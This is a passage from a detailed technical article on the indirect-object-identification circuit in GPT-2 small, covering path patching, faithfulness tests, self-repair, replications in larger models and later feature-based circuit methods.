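In the example, John is the subject of the second clause and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, so the team called the task indirect object identification. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with people's names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every inserted word was a single token, so sentences from the same template lined up position by position. In some sentences the repeated name came second in the first clause, as in the example, and in others it came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to").

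"Interpretability in the Wild" scored the model by the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one at the final "to". The average difference across 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, presumably because such a sentence can also continue with words like "the" or "his".

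The team used mean ablation to knock out a head. They ran the model on sentences from the same template with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and averaged the head's output at each position. Then they ran the model on an ordinary task sentence and replaced the head's output with that average.

The choice of three-name sentences matters because every ordinary task sentence repeats one name, so an average over ordinary sentences would preserve the information that a name has been repeated, which the model needs to solve the task. Three-name sentences repeat no name. Their average keeps the grammar, including the fact that a name is due next, but loses the information about which name. The resulting circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. The team had also tried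 setting outputs to zero, but this gave noisy results.

### From the repeated name to the answer

A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly this. They label heads by layer and position within the layer, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers.

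| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that record to link the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence |
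| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the answer mainly when the name movers are missing |

A head attends to a position when it puts much of its attention weight there. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its location into the residual stream.

Previous-token and induction heads produce the same signal less directly. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match the name against this record and attend to "went". Induction heads were already known to continue repeated sequences, for example by raising the score of "went" when a text contains "John went" and later "John". In this circuit, their output instead signals that "John" has occurred before and where. The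 team did not establish how the output does this.

By now the information about the repetition is stored at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) copy the information to that position, from which they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51.

There the signal changes where the name movers attend. Every head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector from its own position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. It then copies another vector, the value. The S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries so that both occurrences of "John" match less well. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

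The negative name movers also attend to the names but lower the names' scores. "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates that this hedges the prediction and so limits the loss when the model is wrong.

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each acts at only about one token position in the sentence, so the circuit takes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with only one layer and two heads that perfectly solves a symbolic version of the task with six names.

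### Path patching

The team found these heads by starting at the answer and working backwards. Ordinary ablation was too blunt for this, because knocking out an early head also changes every later head that reads its output. The researchers wanted to know whether one component affected another directly. They developed a procedure called path patching, which works as follows for a sender, such as head 9.9, and a receiver, such as the final state of the residual stream:

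1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every head at its saved output from the original sentence, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what now reaches the receiver. Since all other heads are fixed, any change must have come from the sender without passing through another head.
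4. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite the receiver with the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Averaging the effect over more than 200 sentence pairs measures the importance of that path. When the receiver was the final residual stream, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

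The team then tested whether heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position, early in the network, passed it through each head's weights as though the head had attended only to that name, and converted the output to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

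Next they used path patching to find which heads affected the name movers' queries, and identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They then found that the duplicate-token and induction heads affected the S-inhibition heads' values, and that the previous-token heads affected the induction heads' keys.

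One experiment went further into what the S-inhibition heads transmit. Their output could steer attention away from the name "John" wherever it stands, or away from the place where "John" first stood, whatever name is there. To separate these, Wang and colleagues took the heads' output from altered sentences, in which they had swapped the positions, the names or both, and inserted it into the original run. The resulting logit difference was close to

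$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is inverted, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. At that point the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as identity. The position information seemed to be relative: taking the output from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two "Johns", left the logit difference unchanged.

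These experiments covered only the attention heads and left the MLPs intact, but the 26 heads cannot do the task without the MLPs. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together lowers it to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation of what the 26 heads do could still be wrong, so the team defined three tests for it. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when the circuit runs normally and all other heads are mean-ablated. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the set of heads $K$ also knocked out.

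Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone performs like the full model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small.}$$

The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects of different heads in a circuit can cancel out. Without its two negative name movers, the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, more than the full model's. The team also tested a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers and three of the less clear-cut earlier heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's.

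Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms for the same task, and either is enough. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. Knock out that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, though, and the circuit fails while the model carries on. The test therefore requires the two to stay alike under every knockout:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

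With 26 heads there are about 67 million sets $K$, too many to try, so the team sampled them. The circuit performed about as well as the full model when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time. The 13-head circuit performed much worse than the full model. This is the main evidence that the extra heads belong in the explanation.

Then the team searched for sets of heads that would make the circuit fail. A greedy algorithm built each set one head at a time, drawing a few heads at random at each step and adding the one with the largest effect. It found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The others were similar mixtures, so the team could not tell from them what the circuit lacked. The 26-head and 13-head circuits did about equally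 badly on this test.

Minimality guards against the opposite error of including heads that do nothing. For every head $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. For instance, with all the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing backup head 9.0 changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also counts changes in either direction. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, the third name mover, 9.6, passed because removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

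### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To make sure they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out all three known ones at once. They expected the model to fail, but its logit difference fell by only 5%.

Repeating path patching on the damaged model showed why. Heads that had previously contributed slightly were now the main contributors, and the negative name movers did less harm. One of these negative heads, 10.7, now helped. The team labelled eight of the newly important heads backup name movers, using a cut-off they called arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mostly to the subject.

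Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it is a serious problem for measuring importance by ablation. Path patching shows that the name movers account for most of the undamaged model's preference for "Mary", yet the drop of only 5% when they are ablated makes them look unimportant. An experimenter who kept only the heads whose ablation hurt performance might well have left them out.

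The team did not know what caused the effect but suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so the network learns to work without them. Some of the compensation may not require backup heads. Later researchers described negative heads as performing copy suppression, which means lowering the score of a word that earlier heads have already raised. With the name movers gone, there is less to suppress, so the negative heads do less harm. That fits their weaker effect, though it does not by itself explain why head 10.7 changed sign.

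### Sentences designed to mislead the model

If the circuit detects repetition, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. To test this, the team split each sentence in two and inserted a short remark about the other person, such as "Mary had a good day", between the halves. GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the remark mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

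This is a successful prediction about new inputs, which few explanations of neural networks had offered. The researchers cautioned that the examples were simple enough for someone to have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They also did not fully understand why the examples worked. In these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover because "Mary" never appears twice in the sentences the team had studied.

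### How much depends on the test

The 87% figure depends heavily on details of the measurement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
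| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average from more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Of the changes in method, ablating connections instead of whole heads produces the result that is hardest to reconcile with the original one. Redwood's team had described the circuit as a diagram of which heads feed which, but tested it by ablating whole heads. That leaves connections between the remaining heads that are not in the diagram. When Miller and colleagues cut those extra connections, keeping to the token positions in the diagram, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit as drawn favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. They think this test best represents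 the original hypothesis.

The order of averaging can change the result substantially. In a made-up example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first, as Redwood's team did, gives 2.5 out of 3.5, or 71%. Taking percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

The example also shows that an average near 100% can hide sentences on which the circuit scores far below 100% and others on which it scores far above. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

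None of this gives a single correct score to replace 87%. A circuit described by its connections should be tested by cutting connections, but other choices about the test depend on the question being asked. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name is due, so a circuit that passes such a test must include whatever produces that information. Mean ablation supplies the information, so the circuit doesn't have to produce it. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a full description of the ablation, and comparing percentages from different papers can mislead.

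The roles of individual heads have held up better than the overall score. Wang and colleagues had checked several of these roles on random tokens, outside the indirect-object task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) supports one of these checks. It ranks GPT-2's heads by how strongly they show the induction pattern on repeated random text, and two of its top five, 5.5 and 6.9, are in the circuit. The other three, 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10, are not, so an induction head does not automatically take part in this task. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) likewise treats 4.11 as a previous-token head. Removing one component of that head's attention computation raised the model's loss on an induction task by about half, which is consistent with induction heads depending on it.

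Some evidence also supports Redwood's grouping of the heads. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, reasoned that if two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should hardly change the model's output. They tried this for every pair among 18 of the circuit's heads, separately replacing the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it writes. They then scored how well the published classes fit the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. The classes scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The classes are clearly better than chance but far from cleanly separated.

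### Why reported success rates range from 13% to 99%

Two papers from 2026 report much lower success for GPT-2 on this task than the 99.3% originally reported. If they measured the same thing, the circuit would explain something the model often fails to do.

| Source | Sentences | Criterion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | Correct name scores above the repeated name | 99.3% |
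| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 from 4 templates | First word generated is the correct name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500 from 1 template | Correct name is the top-scoring token | 13% |
| Xu | Same | Correct name scores above the repeated name | 57% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model write a continuation and counted it as correct only if the first word was the right name. Under this stricter criterion, a model that continues with "the" fails even if it ranks "Mary" far above "John". The model was correct 79.7% of the time, and somewhat more often with four other random seeds, up to 85.7%. They describe the 79.7% as within the range of the original paper, but that paper gives no rate of this kind. Its nearest equivalent is an average probability of 49% for the right name, which is low enough that another word could often come first.

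Most of the failures came from sentences whose object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 sentences, compared with 19 of the 255 that used the other seven objects (a 92.5% success rate). A likely reason is that "gave the keys to" often leads on to something other than a person's name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected an internal feature that responds to cryptographic keys, but when they deleted it, accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Researchers had treated the objects as interchangeable, but the model's accuracy depends on which object is used.

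*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) also compares one name with the other, so the difference in criterion cannot explain the 57% it reports. The template does not look responsible either, because "When … and … went to the …, … gave a … to" is almost word for word the original example, though Xu chose the words to be single tokens for three other models.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different network. Xu calls the model "GPT-2 124M" without specifying whose weights it has. A companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), uses the same label for a network with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's public training code, on a different collection of web text. That network's five clearest induction heads are 7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10, none of which is in the top five for OpenAI's model. Its strongest previous-token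 head is 6.9, which is an induction head in OpenAI's model.

If the 13% and 57% come from that network, they do not contradict the 99.3%. They would show that a model of GPT-2 small's size and design can fail to learn the task, and that a head's number does not indicate what the head does in a model with different weights.

### The circuit as an answer key

Tracing the circuit by hand took a team of researchers a great deal of work, and nobody could repeat that for every behaviour of a large model. Other researchers have therefore tried to automate the search. They needed known circuits to test their programs against, and this one became the most studied circuit in any language model.

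ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is a well-known program of this kind, which Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, published with other colleagues in 2023. It works backward through the network from the output, ablating each connection in turn and discarding it if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit, and a researcher can count how many of them also appear in the published circuit.

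Miller and colleagues warn that such a comparison can penalise a program for a correct answer. They demonstrated this on tiny transformers whose weights came from a compiler, so the exact algorithm was known in advance. In one of them, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so whether it belongs in the answer key depends on the ablation. Earlier researchers had built the key using the first kind of ablation but run ACDC and two other methods with the second, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues built the key using the same ablation as the methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

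The published GPT-2 circuit is an imperfect answer key for programs that search for circuits automatically, such as ACDC. Redwood's team tested the circuit by replacing activations with averages at particular token positions, while ACDC replaces them with activations from another sentence at all positions. If ACDC finds a different circuit, the cause may be an error or this difference in method.

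More recent systems also automate the next step, working out what each head does. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the heads of a known circuit. For each head, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed sentences to test them, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. Across six circuits from earlier papers, the agent came reasonably close to the human experts. But a simpler system, in which Claude received one fixed batch of results and could not run experiments, did about as well.

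One possible reason is that Claude already knew the answer. When asked what it knew about this circuit, without any experimental data, it gave a nearly correct list of the classes, their functions and the head numbers. It correctly identified all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, but added 1.4, which is not in the circuit, to the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terminology, so a reader of its output would have had little reason to suspect prior knowledge.

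To test how much memory contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled data into the experimental results. If Claude had been reciting the paper, this should have made little difference. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was relying considerably on the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the pattern was still detectable or because Claude had memorized it.

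## The search for the same circuit in larger models

Before publishing, Wang and colleagues at Redwood took a preliminary look for their circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer. But some of those heads did not attend to the two names, so the team suspected that these heads did something more complicated than the name movers it had already found.

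Attention head numbers do not carry over between models, but heads in different models might perform the same functions and pass information to each other in the same order.

### GPT-2 medium and the Pythia family

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traced the whole circuit in GPT-2 medium with path patching and found every class of head that Redwood had described. The main difference was in the negative name movers, which in GPT-2 small attend to both names and lower the score of the right answer. GPT-2 medium has one active negative name mover, head 19.1. It attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", the wrong answer, which helps the model choose the right one. It was the most important head for the model's preference.

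They then looked for the same heads in a task about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. S-inhibition heads direct the movers away from the wrong name in the name task, while three other heads direct them towards the right object in the colour task.

GPT-2 medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, which did not help the model choose between them. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the network behave as it did in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads form a unit that the model can use in more than one task.

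EleutherAI's Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size because they share a design and training data. EleutherAI also saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed four simple tasks through these snapshots. Ablating every connection in every snapshot would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

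Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task. The starting weights may also have little effect on when attention heads like these emerge. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at similar points in training in differently seeded copies of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

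Individual heads did not keep the same function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. When heads stopped performing a function, other heads began performing it, and the model's performance stayed level.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the circuit by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, most scores were above 50%, and the score for the last step, in which heads raise or lower the names' logits, was above 70%. The scores stayed steady even as individual heads changed roles. Only the smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

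The method favoured the known circuit, because it counted a head only if the head passed a test for its expected role and ablating it reduced the logit difference. The results show that the familiar mechanism is present and accounts for much of the behaviour. Other mechanisms could also contribute at the earlier steps, where scores were just above 50%. Tigges and colleagues left out the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because tracing their circuits would have required too much computation.

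### Models with different training

Xu compared Pythia 1B with two models from another developer, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three models ranked the right name above the repeated one in more than 99% of sentences.

For each role in Redwood's circuit, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern. For example, a head counted as a candidate name mover if it attended from the final "to" mainly to "Mary". Xu then mean-ablated the candidates and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. For two of the roles, Xu repeated the experiment with ten random sets of other heads from the same layers.

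| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random heads, same layers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Five S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random heads, same layers | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. Pythia depended most on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name movers. In Pythia, ablating the heads that looked like name movers slightly improved accuracy. Xu concludes that the answer is already in the residual stream before these heads run, and that they read it rather than produce it.

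That conclusion may be too strong. Xu's test might also have missed the name movers' contribution in GPT-2 small, because backup heads make up for their loss. In Pythia 1B, ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the wrong name more likely than the right one. The name movers evidently contributed something once other heads could no longer compensate.

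The choice of score also affects which heads seem important. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left its accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference, the measure Redwood used, from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE's accuracy is also low before ablation because its top prediction is often not a name, so a change in accuracy may have little to do with the choice between the two names.

These differences may explain much of the apparent conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers mattered in Pythia. They kept only heads whose ablation reduced the logit difference, and they scored the name movers together with the heads that suppress repeated names.

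Another of Xu's tasks gives a clearer example of a misleading attention pattern. The prompt says where two people live and then asks about one of them. Xu chose the five heads in Pythia 1B that seemed to look up the right city. Ablating all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one also raised it. Four of the five mostly attend to the first token of any text, and all five attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one. Backup heads cannot explain this result, because the model did better without the five heads.

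Xu reports that, across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve combinations had both the same most important group of heads and the same effect size. Requiring the effect sizes to match makes this result easy to get. In OLMoE, previous-token heads were the most important group in three of the four tasks, which suggests more regularity than the main result does.

### One task, several circuits

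Changing the sentence can also change the circuit, even within one model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 small and two much larger open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote several versions of the name task by adding a third person, reversing the order of the names, using the passive voice or replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

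For each version, they found a circuit with the gradient method Tigges and colleagues had used, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then ran each circuit on a related version and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on that version. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Model | Pairs of versions | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
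|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Only 3 of the 21 pairs transferred in both directions. Across all four tasks in the study, 43 of 136 pairs did. The larger models did no worse than GPT-2 small on the name task, so narrow circuits are not a problem only in larger models. Redwood's explanation may have been narrower than its name suggests, even in the model Redwood developed it for.

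Even when transfer failed in both directions, the two circuits still shared about 62% of their connections in the median case. A circuit is also harder to test on versions of the task that the model often fails. GPT-2 small got only 60.8% of the three-person sentences right, compared with about 99% of the ordinary ones.

Rai and colleagues also showed that even a circuit with a high faithfulness score can be a mixture of mechanisms. On their scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than a fully corrupted one. In Llama, a circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using equal numbers of both kinds of problem scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 55% were in only the box circuit, 15% in only the addition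 circuit and 28% in both.

A researcher given only the last circuit and its scores might conclude that the model adds numbers and tracks boxes in the same way. Differences within a single task could also go unnoticed, because the average score of Redwood's circuit cannot show whether the model handles every template the same way.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping sentences by which connections matter for each one, and finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the versions in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

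### Architecture and size

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the type of attention a model uses matters more than its size for how hard its circuits are to find. Researchers have often expected the search to be harder in larger models because circuits would spread over more components. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values, while the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values.

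Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance. The tests used Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

| Task | Pythia, small to large | Qwen2.5, small to large |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random sequence | more than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
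| Recalling facts that every model in the family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

For the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh also gives a figure of eight for recalling facts, which conflicts with the one in the table.

The contrast is large, but the two counts may not measure the same thing. Each shared set of keys and values in these Qwen models serves six or seven query heads. According to Venkatesh, ablating one set disrupts all of them, which is more heads than any of the Pythia models lost on the name task.

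Another problem is that the most important head for the name task in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0, which reads the token vectors before any other processing. Ablating it might damage nearly everything the model does, and layer 0 was also the bottleneck for recalling facts. Venkatesh's control, which ablated a random head in a middle layer, cannot rule this out. In Xu's experiments on OLMo, ablating five random heads, all from layer 0, cut accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week by 57.5 points on average.

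Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models. Still, the largest Pythia model needed fewer ablations on the name task than the smallest, which is evidence against a simple rule that circuits spread out with size. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger Pythia models tended to contain more components (a correlation of 0.72 on this task), but a circuit can gain components while still depending heavily on a few.

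Redwood's head map holds up mainly as a list of roles to look for in other models. Models from several families contain heads with the familiar attention patterns, and in GPT-2 medium and Pythia many of these heads do the expected jobs. The most important group of heads varies with the model, the sentence and the score. The largest model in these comparisons has 8 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the name task at frontier scale.

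### Patching a 70-billion-parameter model

In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on a much larger model, the company's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They chose multiple-choice questions because smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do them. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing among four options, and reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 68% of the time.

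The researchers concentrated on how Chinchilla finds the letter once it knows which answer is correct, and left aside how it knows the answer. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads altogether, so patching them one at a time would have been expensive. They used the fact that every component adds its output to the residual stream. If component $f$ outputs the vector $f(p)$ on prompt $p$, its direct contribution to the logits is

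$$\Delta_f(p) = \frac{1}{r_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits and $r_p$ is the size of that stream, which the model divides out. A single run gives this figure for every component.

Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions to the right letter. To check them, the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question and inserted these components' activations from another question with a different correct letter. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the second question.

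Some heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it. Others attended to all the letters about equally, or mostly to one fixed letter. Working backwards, the researchers found a head in an earlier layer that carried information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the letter-copying heads used it. This resembles the way S-inhibition heads guide name movers in GPT-2 small, except that the signal points towards the answer instead of away from the wrong name.

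To find out what information the letter-copying heads used, the researchers then reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions. This did not harm the heads' performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list, such as "second option". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

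Patching therefore still worked for locating components in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but it was less successful at showing what those components compute. It also had a familiar weakness, in that the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually. Later layers may have compensated, but the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

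### From heads to features

An attention head can perform unrelated functions in different texts, so naming the heads in a circuit does not fully specify what the circuit computes. Researchers have increasingly built circuits from learned features instead. They obtain these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to plural nouns.

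Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. A typical pair of inputs was "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the score $m$ was how strongly the model preferred one verb form to the other. Replacing each feature in turn would have been too slow. They estimated the effect of changing a feature's activation from its value on the first input, $a$, to its value on the second, $a'$:

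$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

The derivative measures how quickly the score changes as the activation changes. Running the model forward twice and computing gradients once gives an estimate for every feature at once. To improve accuracy, the researchers averaged the derivative over ten points between the two values.

About 100 features and other nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With individual neurons, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. The comparison favors the feature circuits because some of their nodes are error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and removing those in the residual stream severely damaged the model. The scores also cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit,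 since the early layers mostly process specific words that differed between the discovery and test sentences.

The features were still useful for repairing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained one to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, the Pythia classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers examined the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession.

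Deleting these raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining the last layer on the same biased biographies raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The Gemma classifier's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 76.0% after the deletions and to 95.0% after retraining. The researchers also tried this with neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

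In March 2025 Anthropic traced feature circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its smaller and cheaper production model (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The researchers first built a replacement model, a copy of the original in which learned features do the work of the MLPs. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to predict what each MLP would output, with a penalty that kept most features inactive. At layer $\ell$, its features read the residual stream $x^\ell$:

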